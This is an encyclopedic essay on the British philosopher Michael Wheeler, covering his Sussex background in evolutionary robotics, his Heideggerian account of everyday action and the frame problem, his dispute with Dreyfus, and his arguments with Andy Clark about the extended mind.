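# Michael Wheeler: his career and his philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence

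## Training and posts, from Sussex to Stirling

Michael Wheeler (born 1960) is a British philosopher of cognitive science and Emeritus Professor of Philosophy at the University of Stirling in Scotland. He is best known for *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005), in which he draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue for an embodied science of mind. He has also defended the claim that thinking can extend beyond the body, partly in work with the philosopher Andy Clark, and since 2018 he has written about smart machines and the Turing test. Unusually for a reader of Heidegger, he trained among people who built robots, and his early arguments rely heavily on what those robots did.

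### Orthodox cognitive science and its rivals

Cognitive science brings psychologists, linguists, neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers together to explain how minds work. For much of its history, most of them have agreed on what an explanation should look like. On this view, when someone reaches for a cup, the senses deliver signals, the brain builds an inner description of the cup and its location, another process uses that description to work out a plan, and the muscles carry out the plan. The description is a representation, an inner state that stands in for something, usually outside the system, and guides what the system does. The process of working out the plan is computation.

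Wheeler calls research on this pattern orthodox cognitive science. In *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, Wheeler (1993) included most research on neural networks, in which behaviour comes from many simple connected units instead of explicit rules. He grouped it with symbolic programs because researchers in both camps explained thinking as building and manipulating representations.

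The opposing view, embodied-embedded cognition, is that intelligent behaviour arises from brain, body and surroundings working together. On this view, the inner plan is at best part of the explanation in the cup example. The mechanics of the arm also help shape the movement, and each movement changes what the eyes take in next.

Supporters of this view drew on two young research fields, artificial life and evolutionary robotics. Artificial life is the study of living processes by building them in software or robots; the American scientist Chris Langton coined the term in 1987. Evolutionary robotics means designing robot controllers by simulated evolution instead of by hand. The original case for it was practical. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1993) argued that designing controllers by hand becomes prohibitively difficult as robots grow more complex. The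 emphasis later moved towards theory, and in *Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues (2005) presented the method as a scientific tool for studying minimal models of cognition.

### Sussex in the early 1990s

Much of this work took place at the University of Sussex, in the School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences, or COGS. Husbands and O'Shea, in *Coevolution of Biological and Computational Sciences at Sussex*, trace the school to a teaching programme founded in 1974 by Max Clowes, who worked on vision, the philosopher Aaron Sloman, the psychologist Alistair Chalmers and Margaret Boden, who worked between philosophy and psychology. A second group, with strong interests in neuroscience and evolution, arrived in the late 1980s and early 1990s. According to Husbands and O'Shea, it included Harry Barrow, Andy Clark, Dave Cliff, Inman Harvey, Phil Husbands and Wheeler, and these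 six formed the Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems group in 1991. Husbands's University of Sussex biography gives the year as 1992, which fits better with the start of Wheeler's doctorate.

*Artificial Life* (Risan, 1997) is an unusually close account of COGS by an anthropologist who spent eight months there in 1994. The school then had about sixty staff and roughly as many doctoral students. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff made up the core of the artificial life group, with four or five other researchers and between ten and twenty doctoral students involved to varying degrees. They met every fortnight in term for a reading group whose acronym, ALERGIC, was a joke about their reaction to older artificial intelligence. Across the campus, neuroscientists were studying the nervous systems of insects and molluscs, and the two groups went to each other's seminars. Both were convinced that the way to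 understand behaviour was to start with simple animals.

Researchers there were already reading Heidegger. When Risan described the planned fieldwork at the weekly seminar, one of them thought it sounded Heideggerian and copied out a chapter of *Being-in-the-World*, a commentary on Heidegger by the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Risan doesn't name the researcher, but does thank Wheeler, who comes second in a long list.

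### The robot that approached triangles

One of the group's experiments shows why a philosopher might care about their work. In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) described a robot about 15 centimetres across that hung from an overhead frame. Motors on the frame moved it around a dark-walled arena as though it were running on two wheels. A camera pointed down at a tilted mirror, which turned to face the way the robot was heading.

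The controller's only visual input was three numbers from 0 to 15, each the average brightness of a circular patch of the camera's image. Artificial genes set the positions and sizes of the patches. Other genes set the wiring of a small neural network that turned the numbers into motor commands, so the "eye" and the "brain" evolved together. The network did not learn, and its wiring stayed the same throughout a robot's life.

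Each generation contained thirty controllers, and testing them all took about an hour and a half because each had to drive the real machine. A program scored them, bred more often from the better ones, introduced mutations and carried the best one over unchanged. Harvey and colleagues picked a controller whose behaviour seemed interesting from a random first batch and filled the next generation with copies of it. They then bred controllers to approach a strip of white paper 150 centimetres wide, and later one 22 centimetres wide.

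The researchers then used descendants of those controllers for the hard task. They fixed two white paper shapes to one wall, an isosceles triangle and a rectangle, both 21 centimetres wide and 29.5 centimetres high. The robot started from four positions near the opposite wall. Twenty times in each run, the program gave it points for how much closer it had moved to the triangle. The program tripled those points once the robot was within a set distance of the triangle, and subtracted a penalty if it came equally close to the rectangle. After about fifteen generations, some controllers steered the robot to the triangle and not the rectangle from all four starting points. The best of them did much the same from many other positions near the opposite wall.

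Harvey and colleagues then analysed how the winning network worked. It used only two of its three patches. The robot drove straight ahead when patch 2 was bright and patch 1 was dark, and turned in the other combinations they describe. It therefore rotated on the spot until an edge of white paper lit patch 2 alone, then set off. If the edge belonged to the rectangle, both patches soon filled with white as the robot drew near, and it swung away towards the triangle. The triangle also entered patch 1 as the robot approached, but because of the triangle's shape and the position of the patches, a slight turn was enough to darken patch 1 again, and the robot continued almost on its old course.

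The robot told the triangle from the rectangle by relying on where two patches sat, its own turning and the geometry of the paper. Nobody had given it a way to extract outlines, stored descriptions of the shapes to compare them with, or a map of the arena, though an orthodox engineer would probably have included the first two and perhaps the map. The scoring program tracked the robot's position, but the controller had no access to that information. The result was awkward for the orthodox view because the task seems to require an inner model of the world, yet the robot did it without one. Success at such a task is therefore poor evidence that a model is there.

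The edge of the rectangle produces the same "patch 2 bright, patch 1 dark" pattern as the triangle, and the two shapes differ in how that pattern changes as the robot moves. This counts against a defender of representation who argues that the pattern is itself an inner stand-in for the triangle, if a thin one. A better objection is that the result may not extend far beyond the experiment. The arena held two white shapes against dark walls. Some controllers from the earlier stages chased spots of reflected light when tried from new positions, and controllers that had evolved in daylight worked badly under artificial light at night. The experiment gives no reason to think that a creature could plan a journey or think about an absent friend by the same means.

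### Wheeler's first papers and the thesis

Wheeler wrote the 1993 paper as a doctoral student, before the triangle experiment appeared. In it he thanked Boden, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands for comments and cited the group's earlier robots. The paper defends the idea that cognition is better described in terms of dynamical systems, the mathematics of how things change over time, than in terms of computation. It starts from an example by the philosopher Tim van Gelder, whose 1992 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* was a favourite at COGS.

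Van Gelder's example is James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. A spindle turns with the engine and carries two hinged arms with a metal ball on each. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve; when it slows, they drop and open the valve. A computational device for the same job would repeatedly measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate a correction and apply it. Watt's device has no such stages, and van Gelder concluded that it has no representations either.

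Wheeler sided with van Gelder against the natural reply that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. Van Gelder gave two reasons. The arm angle controls the engine speed as well as responding to it, and the two match neatly only when the engine is running steadily, whereas the governor is needed when it is not. On this view, governor and engine are better described as coupled. In the equations for each system, some quantities change as part of that system (its state variables) and others influence it from outside (its parameters). Two systems are coupled when the state variables of each set parameters of the other. Engine speed is a state variable of the engine and a parameter of the governor, and the arm angle, through the valve, acts on the engine in turn.

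Van Gelder had supported the comparison between people and steam governors by pointing to dynamical models of decision-making and motor control. Wheeler thought that an abstract dynamical model could be as cut off from the world as an abstract computational one, so he preferred to argue from robots. He argued that real thinkers have bodies and are always in some environment, so a mind is primarily a control system for acting there and is best studied by starting with simple but complete agents. He held that dynamical systems theory suits those agents best, and concluded that it therefore suits cognition in general.

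The American researcher Randall Beer, whose account of coupled agents and environments Wheeler adopted, allowed that deliberate reasoning, such as doing mathematics, might be computation. Wheeler accepted that only empirical research could settle how much of the mind would turn out to be computational, but he expected the traditional style of explanation to become "increasingly marginalized".

His argument about the word "representation" was stronger. Harvey had told him about a plant that turns to face the sunrise about an hour before dawn. Two colleagues, Ron Chrisley and Chris Thornton, maintained that such a plant must have a representation of the sun. Wheeler replied that if this counts as a representation, the word means little more than "inner state", and nobody denies that thinking creatures have inner states. He took another example from Beer, an industrial distillation column in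 which the concentrations of chemicals affect a company's performance without representing anything about the company. For orthodox cognitive science to be a claim worth arguing over, its defenders must explain what makes an inner state a representation.

Wheeler remarked in a footnote that Heidegger, who took our being embedded in a world so seriously, had also written at length about time. He admitted that the comparison smacked of name-dropping and left working it out as "a job for another day". He returned to it fairly soon, and by 1995 he was proposing a Heideggerian framework for artificial life, on the grounds that the persistent problems of orthodox cognitive science came from a division between subject and object that it had inherited from Descartes. In the meantime, he and Peter de Bourcier had published a study of aggression among simulated animals, so he had some experience of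 building the kind of system he theorised about.

His thesis, *The Philosophy of Situated Activity*, which Boden supervised, is part of the same body of work. Its title uses the 1993 paper's term "situated activity", meaning what embodied agents do while actively engaged with their surroundings.

### Posts after Sussex

According to his CV at the European Forum Alpbach, Wheeler worked on his doctorate from 1992 to 1995 and received the degree in 1996. From 1995 to 1999 he was a Junior Research Fellow in philosophy at Christ Church, Oxford. He also belonged to the university's Department of Experimental Psychology and held a fellowship at its McDonnell-Pew Centre for Cognitive Neuroscience, so he was again working among scientists. He then spent a year as a postdoctoral research fellow at Stirling (1999–2000) and was a lecturer at Dundee from 2000 to 2004.

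Wheeler continued to work with Sussex researchers after moving to Scotland. At Dundee, he wrote jointly with seven other researchers in artificial life and related fields, including Husbands and Bullock. The group came from departments of philosophy, computing and linguistics. He also edited *The Evolution of Cultural Entities* (2002), a collection on evolutionary approaches to culture, with Boden and the physicist John Ziman.

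Wheeler's view of the 1990s had meanwhile cooled a little. In *Friends Reunited?*, a talk for a seminar in Lisbon, Wheeler (2002) asked whether ideas such as representation and computation really are ill-suited to explaining fluid, moment-to-moment action. In an article with the same main title, Wheeler (2005) looked back on the "heady, revolutionary days of the 1990s" and reported that artificial-life roboticists were no longer bitterly opposed to representation. He thought this reconciliation was fragile, because evolved robots still posed two serious challenges to explaining real-time action by representations.

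In 2004 he returned to Stirling, where he was successively senior lecturer, reader and professor. During these years he edited *The Mechanical Mind in History* (MIT Press, 2008) with Husbands and Owen Holland, the second book to come out of his time at Sussex. Wheeler's chapter is on Descartes and the mechanisation of mind. The book also includes an interview with John Maynard Smith, the founding dean of biology at Sussex, who had encouraged work on artificial intelligence there in the 1960s.

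Wheeler is now Emeritus Professor at Stirling. Stirling's online record for his *Extended Consciousness* (2015) and the joint St Andrews and Stirling list on the University of St Andrews' *Academic staff* page both give this title, but neither includes the date of the change. Some older profiles, including the University of Edinburgh's *Prof Michael Wheeler*, still list him as Professor.

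## Heidegger and the science of everyday action

Wheeler developed his Heideggerian framework at length in *Reconstructing the Cognitive World: The Next Step* (MIT Press, 2005). He argued that orthodox cognitive science still relies on Descartes's picture of the mind and that Heidegger described everyday action better. He also thought that some roboticists were already building machines that fit Heidegger's description, whether or not they had read him.

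### What orthodox researchers kept from Descartes

Few cognitive scientists believe in Descartes's immaterial soul. Wheeler's claim was that they had kept his account of how thought leads to action. He broke that account into eight principles, which Masís (2014), in *Naturalizing Dasein. Aporias of the Neo-Heideggerian Approach in Cognitive Science*, quotes in full. In plainer words, they are:

- A thinker is ordinarily a subject facing a world of separate objects.
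- Representations, and what the mind does with them, explain intelligence.
- Most intelligent action comes from general-purpose reasoning, which retrieves the relevant representations and works out from them what to do.
- Perception is a kind of inference.
- Action guided by perception runs in cycles of sensing, representing, planning and moving.
- The surroundings supply problems, sensory input and a stage on which to carry out plans.
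- Bodily details may matter to the content of some sensations, but scientists can otherwise understand how the mind produces action without studying the body.
- Good explanations of thinking seldom need to mention timing in any detail.

For each of the eight principles, Wheeler tried to show either that nearly all orthodox researchers take it for granted or that it is central to some of their best-known work. He did not say that every researcher accepts all eight. One of his examples is Shakey, a robot from the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s. Shakey's software turned television images into a description, in formal logic, of rooms, doors and objects. A planning program used the description to choose a series of actions, and other software translated the plan into motor commands.

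Welchman (2008), in a review of *Reconstructing the Cognitive World*, admired Wheeler's scholarship on Descartes but doubted that an accurate account of Descartes mattered if cognitive scientists had been misled by a caricature. That seems right, but it does little to weaken Wheeler's argument, because the robot Shakey works the same way regardless of who first thought of its design.

Wheeler wanted to keep part of the orthodox approach. He distinguished online intelligence, which is fluidly adjusting behaviour to what is happening now, from offline intelligence, such as weighing the pros and cons of a decision. Driving a familiar route to work is online, even though it involves navigating and stopping at red lights. Planning the next paragraph of a review with the book closed is offline, and the orthodox account may well be correct for that kind of thinking. Wheeler had also softened his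 position on computation. Wong (2006), in another review of the book, explains that Wheeler now treated computational systems as one kind of dynamical system, so researchers no longer had to choose between the two.

Wheeler complained that orthodox researchers had taken offline reflection as their model for everything else. Wong replied that Wheeler gave no positive argument for putting everyday action first, except by citing Heidegger. Wheeler's case therefore depends heavily on Heidegger's description of everyday action.

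### Three ways of meeting a hammer

Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927) is a work of phenomenology, the close examination of ordinary experience to find what gives it its form. In its best-known example, a carpenter whose work is going well pays no attention to her hammer and has no sense of herself as a subject facing an object. Heidegger calls the hammer in this situation ready-to-hand. It is a hammer because of its place among nails, boards, things to build and the skill of using it. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, stresses that labeling a lump of wood and metal "for hammering" would leave all of this out.

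The carpenter encounters a thing as un-ready-to-hand when it is broken, missing, or in the way, as when the head of her hammer works loose. She now has a problem in her work, and she notices the hammer as a tool that she can't use. If she steps back and asks what it weighs, it becomes present-at-hand, an object with properties that it would have in any setting. On Heidegger's account, scientists encounter things in this way.

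Wheeler treated smooth use and detached study as the ends of a spectrum and placed most everyday activity between them. Welchman points out that Heidegger recognised only two categories, and that Wheeler got the third from Dreyfus's reading of a passage about broken equipment.

Wheeler then matched each part of the spectrum to a kind of machine. Programs like Shakey's resemble a person studying present-at-hand objects. Robots that link sensing directly to movement resemble the carpenter absorbed in his work. In *Naturalizing Dasein and other (Alleged) Heresies* (2012), Wheeler gave the example of the Sussex robot that approached triangles, because it never stopped to build a map or a plan. He admitted that generalising from it to people was "obviously hazardous".

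### Representations for action

Wheeler's example of the un-ready-to-hand was a robot that Nicolas Franceschini and two colleagues described in 1992. Its task was to reach a light without hitting anything. Wheeler (2008) explains in *Cognition in Context* how it works. The main visual system, modelled partly on a fly's eye, detects only motion, so it is blind when the robot stands still. When the robot moves, obstacles shift across its field of view, and the robot uses these shifts to make a temporary "snap map" of the obstacles' directions from its own body. A second temporary map combines those directions with the direction of the light. The robot then takes the heading closest to the light that avoids every obstacle it has detected, and repeats the process.

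The robot never calculates an obstacle's shape or absolute position, and its maps represent the obstacle only as a region to steer away from. Wheeler calls states like these action-oriented representations, adapting a term from Andy Clark. They are temporary inner states, specific to a task and a context, that encode the world in terms of what to do. Wheeler thinks people represent things in much the same way when they deal with a practical problem.

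In 1993 he had challenged orthodox researchers to say what makes an inner state a representation, and the book contains his own answer. The state must stand in for something, and the system must also have what he called homuncularity, meaning that it divides into parts that have their own jobs and pass information to one another. The fly-like robot meets this condition. Its motion detectors produce the snap map, another part uses that to make the second map, and a third turns the result into movement.

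Wheeler used this condition to answer more radical critics of representation. They argued that if the causes of behaviour lie in the body and surroundings as well as the brain, nothing in the brain can explain the behaviour by representing the world. He replied that a creature can rely heavily on its body and surroundings and still contain representations, as long as its inner parts communicate in this way.

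Welchman found two weaknesses here. Defining representation in terms of "information" and "communication" risks circularity, a problem Wheeler acknowledged but did not solve. Evolution may also produce few systems with such clearly distinct parts. Adrian Thompson ran simulated evolution on a silicon chip whose units were already organised to communicate, and the resulting design bypassed the units and exploited uncontrolled physical properties of the chip. Wheeler cited this experiment and thought that only further research could settle the matter. The experiment is still awkward for him because, according to Welchman, the only example of action-oriented representation Wheeler worked through in the book is the fly-like robot, which engineers designed rather than evolved.

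### The frame problem

Wheeler's main test for any theory of intelligence is the frame problem: how a system takes account of what is relevant without checking everything it knows. It began as a technical problem in logic-based artificial intelligence, where researchers needed a way to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. Philosophers later saw a wider problem, because almost anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant.

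Giving the system rules for picking out what is relevant does not solve the problem, because it needs further rules to decide which of those rules are relevant now, and so on without end. Dreyfus's example is a program that interprets a picture. To recognise two dots as eyes, it must already have identified a face. To identify the face, it must pick out the features that count, which depends on identifying the sort of scene in the picture.

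Some theorists reply that people rely on rough shortcuts. Wheeler answers that the problem comes back if the right moment to use a shortcut depends on the context. If the shortcut works the same way everywhere, there is no reason to expect that what it leaves out will be irrelevant.

Dreyfus attributed the regress to where orthodox designers start. They begin with elements that have no context, such as light levels at the eye, and try to add relevance afterwards. The additions have no context either, so they need additions of their own. Heidegger had denied that people start with such elements. What we first hear, he wrote, is a motorcycle or a creaking wagon, and it takes an artificial frame of mind to hear a pure noise. He used the term thrownness for the condition of always finding oneself already in a situation where things matter. Dreyfus concluded that the frame problem does not arise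 for creatures in this condition.

Wheeler agreed with this as far as it went, but thought it would not persuade a scientist. He borrowed a point from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that researchers abandon a troubled framework only when they have a credible rival. To provide one, Wheeler had to show how a physical mechanism could be "thrown" in Heidegger's sense.

### One context and many

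In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler divided the frame problem in two. The intra-context frame problem is how a mechanism acts flexibly and appropriately within one context. The inter-context frame problem is how it adapts to new contexts when nobody can list them in advance.

One of Wheeler's favourite examples for the intra-context problem, also in the 2005 book, is Barbara Webb's robot model of a cricket. A female cricket finds a mate by following the male's song. Her eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer the sound, so she can reach him by continuing to move towards that side. She also has to ignore other noises. Two nerve cells, one for each ear, link her eardrums to her movements, and their activity dies away at a rate that fits the rhythm of her species' song, so sounds with a different rhythm don't produce the right movements. She therefore never has to identify sounds in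 general and then work out which ones matter.

Wheeler concluded that context is built into the mechanism. It works properly only when the relevant sound is present, so nothing inside the cricket has to represent the situation as one of finding a mate. He calls such arrangements of brain, body and surroundings special-purpose adaptive couplings, and in later work "thrown machines". One objection is that human contexts are cultural and human skills are mostly learned. Wheeler replied that learning could install mechanisms of the same kind, which may be true, but the cricket example is not evidence that it does.

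No collection of such mechanisms seems able to cope with unforeseen contexts. Wheeler therefore appealed to what Clark calls continuous reciprocal causation to address the inter-context problem. In such a system, each part's contribution shapes and is shaped by those of many other parts, and all of these contributions can change radically over time.

His example was the GasNet, a type of neural network that Husbands and colleagues introduced in 1998. Its units pass signals along connections and also release a simulated gas that spreads through the network and changes how other units respond. A handful of units can thus reorganise themselves on a large scale. As reciprocal causation increases, parts with stable functions become harder to identify, so the concept of representation, in Wheeler's sense, no longer applies. He suggested that a single system might alternate between the two kinds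 of organisation, and Husbands told him that some GasNets seemed to do this.

Wheeler called the evidence "far from decisive", which is if anything generous. The evolved GasNets he cites controlled robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks. They show that a small network can reorganise itself, but not that it would do so in the way a new situation requires.

### The dispute with Dreyfus

Dreyfus had been using Heidegger to criticise artificial intelligence since the 1960s, and much of Wheeler's analysis came from him. But Dreyfus called Wheeler's version "pseudo Heideggerian". He took Wheeler's statement of the frame problem, which asks how a system retrieves the relevant items from all its beliefs, and replaced "beliefs" with "representations". Dreyfus thought Wheeler had reintroduced the problem, because a robot with action-oriented representations must still find the relevant ones.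 He also thought Wheeler had neglected background coping, the general familiarity with the world that underlies both using and repairing tools and involves no representations.

Dreyfus looked to Walter Freeman's research on smell in rabbits for a science of this familiarity. Freeman reported that when an animal learns to respond to a new odour, its brain activity patterns for all the other odours change too. Dreyfus thought this could explain how experience changes the way the whole world appears to an animal without its brain storing a description of that world.

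Wheeler answered that a representation's role is what matters. The fly-like robot's maps represent obstacles but not the context. The robot doesn't search a store of maps for the right one, because its special-purpose design already determines what is relevant. He admitted that he had paid too little attention to background coping and agreed that reciprocal causation explains part of it. He still held that special-purpose couplings are just as basic, because they account for sensitivity to relevance within a context.

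This refutes the claim that every representation raises the frame problem. It is a weaker answer to Dreyfus's complaint about the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks's robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, so Dreyfus thought they avoided the problem without solving it. Franceschini's team decided beforehand that lights and obstacles would matter, and natural selection did something similar for the cricket. Unlike many early programs, the machines Wheeler discusses work in real surroundings, but they did not have to discover what was relevant there.

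By 2012 Wheeler was challenging Dreyfus in turn. Dreyfus had linked changes of context to shifts of attention, and shifts of attention to the reshaping of patterns in the brain. Wheeler argued that if a shift of attention causes the reshaping, we still don't know why attention moved to the right thing, and if the reshaping comes first, we don't know why the brain settled on the relevant pattern. He conceded that his own account of switching between contexts had the same gap. He claimed an advantage only within a single context, where he could cite working mechanisms.

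The philosopher Erik Rietveld doubted that the two problems could be separated. He cited a neurological disorder called utilization behaviour, in which patients respond competently to the objects around them but ignore the wider situation. Such a patient may start making a bed in someone else's house. Rietveld thought everyone would behave like this if special-purpose mechanisms controlled their actions. Wheeler replied that the patients' mechanisms might be faulty, or that whatever normally prepares those mechanisms for the situation might have broken down.

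Rietveld had also anticipated that Wheeler might include whose bed it is in the context of bed-making. Rietveld objected that it would then be hard to see what the context leaves out, and that the line between one context and many would disappear. Wheeler called this "a genuine risk" and accepted that he had to provide a theory of how people determine where a context ends. Wong had similarly argued in 2006 that Wheeler's account either worked only under laboratory conditions or needed a better definition of context.

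In *What active inference still can't do*, Parvizi-Wayne (2025) concludes that neither active inference nor any other framework in cognitive science has resolved the problem of relevance. Active inference is a theory on which living things perceive and act so as to keep their predictions accurate.

### Can cognitive science be Heideggerian?

Dreyfus and Wheeler at least agreed that a Heideggerian cognitive science was possible. Two contributors to *Heidegger and Cognitive Science* (2012), which Wheeler edited with Julian Kiverstein, disagreed. Matthew Ratcliffe argued that scientists can study objects only because they already have a sense of belonging to a world, so their science presupposes that sense and cannot explain it. Andrea Rehberg argued that scientists turn whatever they study into an object and therefore cannot understand Dasein, Heidegger's word for the kind of being that humans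 have.

Wheeler replied in his own chapter with a distinction adapted from the philosopher John McDowell. Philosophers typically ask what it is to be a certain kind of thing, while scientists typically ask which causes make such a thing possible. Neither inquiry can replace the other, but each can correct the other. If a creature seemed to perceive its surroundings richly and scientists then found nothing but uniform jelly in its head, we would probably revise our view of what it could do.

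Wheeler therefore defends only a "minimal naturalism". Philosophy must be consistent with science and must ultimately give way when it conflicts with well-supported results, but science need not supply the whole understanding of human life. In the 2005 book he had called a similar rule the Muggle constraint, after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter novels. It forbids explaining how humans work by appealing to magic. Minimal naturalism partly answers Rehberg, because scientists can study the causes of human existence without claiming that causes are all there is to it. Against Ratcliffe, Wheeler argued that Heidegger treated the conditions that make experience possible as historical. These conditions can change as societies change, and science helps change societies.

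Writing two years later, Masís was unpersuaded. He held that revising those conditions in the light of experiments is as absurd as asking for the causal properties of numbers. Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, would have said the same, and Masís thinks Heidegger inherited this view. The disagreement depends on how far Heidegger moved away from Husserl when he treated such conditions as historical.

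Welchman had already complained that the book's case for reading Heidegger as friendly to natural science rested on little more than one sentence of *Being and Time*. In 2012 Wheeler built his case on two passages and admitted that parts of his reading were controversial. Welchman had suggested a simpler option: say that Heidegger inspired the view and leave open whether he held it. Wheeler would lose little by doing this, because how the robots work doesn't depend on what Heidegger believed.

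Welchman also objects to Wheeler's use of Heidegger's descriptions as a guide to scientific mechanisms. Wheeler reasoned that if skilled action involves no experience of rules or representations, scientists should look for mechanisms without them. But speaking one's own language is as smooth as any other skill, and linguists have had considerable success in explaining it by unconscious rules and representations. If they are right, how an activity feels is a poor guide to what produces it. Wheeler does not discuss this case in his 2008 and 2012 papers.

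## The extended mind and the work with Andy Clark

Before the 2005 book, Wheeler and Clark (1999) replied in *Genic representation* to critics who thought that the role of body and surroundings left no room for inner representations. They compared neural states with genes. Genes do not build a body by themselves, but many people think they play a special part in building it. Wheeler and Clark argued that a neural state can play a similarly special part in producing behaviour, if we take the creature's normal surroundings as given.

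That paper was about the brain's role. A year earlier, Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers had made the bolder claim that things outside the skin can be literal parts of a person's thinking, which is known as extended cognition. Wheeler also came to defend this claim, but he and Clark disagreed about how to argue for it.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has mild Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street too.

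Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. It is always within reach, and he trusts what he reads in it without checking. If they are right, the writing in the notebook is part of the physical basis of Otto's belief.

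The extended mind thesis is stronger than the claim that people rely on notebooks to think. *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (Wheeler 2010) illustrates the difference with long multiplication. Pen and paper turn one hard problem into several easy ones and store the intermediate results. Orthodox researchers would say that the thinking happens in the brain and the paper is a tool. Supporters of embodied-embedded cognition may count the hand movements as part of the thinking, but they also regard the paper as a tool. On the extended view, the paper is part of the thinking. Showing that nobody could do the sum without paper would not prove the extended view, because a process can depend on something that is not part of it.

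Wheeler thought that others had already made the case for embodied-embedded cognition many times over. In a 2013 chapter on gesture, he classed his own 2005 book as a contribution to that case. He thought the remaining task was to justify going further, to the extended mind.

### Extended functionalism

Wheeler's justification starts from functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays in a system, and not what it consists of. Pain, for example, might be whatever state injury usually causes and that usually makes a creature wince and want relief. Clark gave the name "extended functionalism" to the view that such roles can be played partly outside the body. Wheeler's argument for it goes roughly as follows:

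1. A state is a mental state of a certain kind because of its causal relations to a system's inputs, its outputs and its other states.
2. Different materials can therefore realise the same mental state. A Martian without neurons could have memories.
3. Nothing in this requires the system to end at the skin. Functionalists traditionally spoke of "sensory inputs" and "behavioural outputs", which suggests a border at the surface of the body, but their theory does not need one.
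4. If something outside the body guides behaviour in the same way as an inner process that we would count as part of thinking, its location is no reason to treat it differently.
5. Anything outside the body that does play such a role is therefore part of the person's mind.

The first three steps of the argument show only that a mind could extend beyond the skin. The fourth step is Clark and Chalmers's parity principle. Even with this principle, the argument needs a real case in which something external plays the same role as something internal.

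Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accept that something other than neurons could in principle support a mind, but think that in human beings nothing else does. They argue that a process as distinctive as thinking should have equally distinctive processes underneath it. In vision, for example, the cornea and lens bend light much as a camera does, and the special chemical processes of nerve cells begin only at the retina.

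Wheeler answered with an example from biology. Vertebrates and fruit flies both use enzymes called alcohol dehydrogenases to break down alcohol, but their enzymes have different structures and use different chemical reactions. One distinctive job can therefore have two different mechanisms. This refutes Adams and Aizawa's principle as a strict law, but they had introduced it with the words "roughly speaking", so it could still hold as a rule of thumb with exceptions.

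Robert Rupert based his objection on memory experiments. People learning pairs of words remember them better if they make up their own link between the words, which psychologists call the generation effect. Someone who looks the pairs up in a notebook gets no such benefit if an experimenter wrote the links. The effect might appear if the owner wrote them, but Rupert thinks this would be an accident of the set-up. He concluded that using a notebook is too different from remembering to count as the same kind of process.

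Wheeler asked what psychologists would make of a person whose memory was entirely in her head but did not show the generation effect. They would want to study her, but they would not deny that she had a memory. The effect is therefore typical of human memory but not essential to it. In Wheeler's view, the essential features are storing information and retrieving it in a way that suits the context.

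Mark Rowlands had warned that this argument could end in stalemate, because Rupert assumes a strict functionalism based on human psychology and Wheeler assumes a looser one. Rupert also objected that a concept of memory broad enough to include notebooks would be too thin to explain anything. Wheeler thought his imaginary subject answered both points, since psychologists would need the broader concept to study her memory.

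That is convincing for one effect. But people also tend to recall the first and last items on a list best, and earlier learning interferes with later learning. A notebook probably has none of these features, and it is less obvious that psychologists would count something as memory if it lacked all of them.

Mark Sprevak argued that a looser standard also risks counting too much as part of the mind. Suppose someone's desktop computer contains a program for calculating dates in the Mayan calendar 5,000 years ahead, and the owner never runs it. A Martian might have the same program in its head, and we would probably count it as part of the Martian's mind. By the parity principle, the program on the desktop is then part of the computer owner's mind, which seems absurd.

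Wheeler replied that being inside a head is not enough to make something part of a mind, even for a Martian. In a note, however, he admitted that our judgements change with the order of the examples. The Martian's unused program seems mental if we think of the Martian first, but not if we start with the computer. He therefore needed a standard for what counts as cognitive that did not depend on these judgements.

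### The disagreement with Clark

Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, looked for that standard while discussing Clark's book *Supersizing the Mind* (2008). He and Clark both think that the comparison in the parity principle should start with the notebook. We imagine something inside the head that does exactly what the notebook does, and ask whether we would count it as part of the person's thinking. If we would, we should count the notebook too, because only the location has changed. Wheeler began his discussion with a common misreading that helps Rupert, in which we first find out how the brain works and then check whether the notebook works the same way.

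In the 2010 paper, Wheeler had compared this to equality before the law. Two citizens are entitled to equal treatment, but a court does not use either one as the standard for judging the other.

Wheeler and Clark disagreed about where the standard for what counts as cognitive comes from. Clark relied on common sense. People have a rough idea of what belongs to thinking and what belongs to, say, digestion, and he thought they could apply it fairly if they ignored location. Wheeler wanted a scientific theory of what makes something part of a cognitive system that doesn't assume in advance where the parts are. Philosophers call such a theory a mark of the cognitive.

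Wheeler's main complaint about common sense was that it already places the mind inside the head. If a protester stole the plans for Heathrow's Terminal 5, people might be pleased or outraged, but they would not think that part of the architect Richard Rogers's mind was missing. They might well agree that the drawings settle what the architect intends, since nobody could keep every detail in mind, but that concerns the intention's content, while the extended view is about where the machinery behind it is located.

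Clark had also suspected that the mechanisms of thought were too varied for a single theory to cover. Some are fast and automatic, for instance, while others are slow and conscious. Wheeler pointed out that the programs of traditional artificial intelligence vary in similar ways, but all work by manipulating symbols.

Clark accepted this point and dropped his suspicion. But in *Finding the Mind* (2010) he called Wheeler's proposal "a splendid idea" that was "almost certainly doomed to failure". He argued that scientists would base their theory on the examples they already accept, which are brains, so the theory would probably favour brains. His example was predictive coding, the theory that the brain works by predicting its own input and correcting the errors. Even if this is true of every brain, written notes and road signs also help people to avoid surprises, and we would still have to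 decide whether to count them as parts of thinking. Clark had come to doubt that any simple scientific test could decide this.

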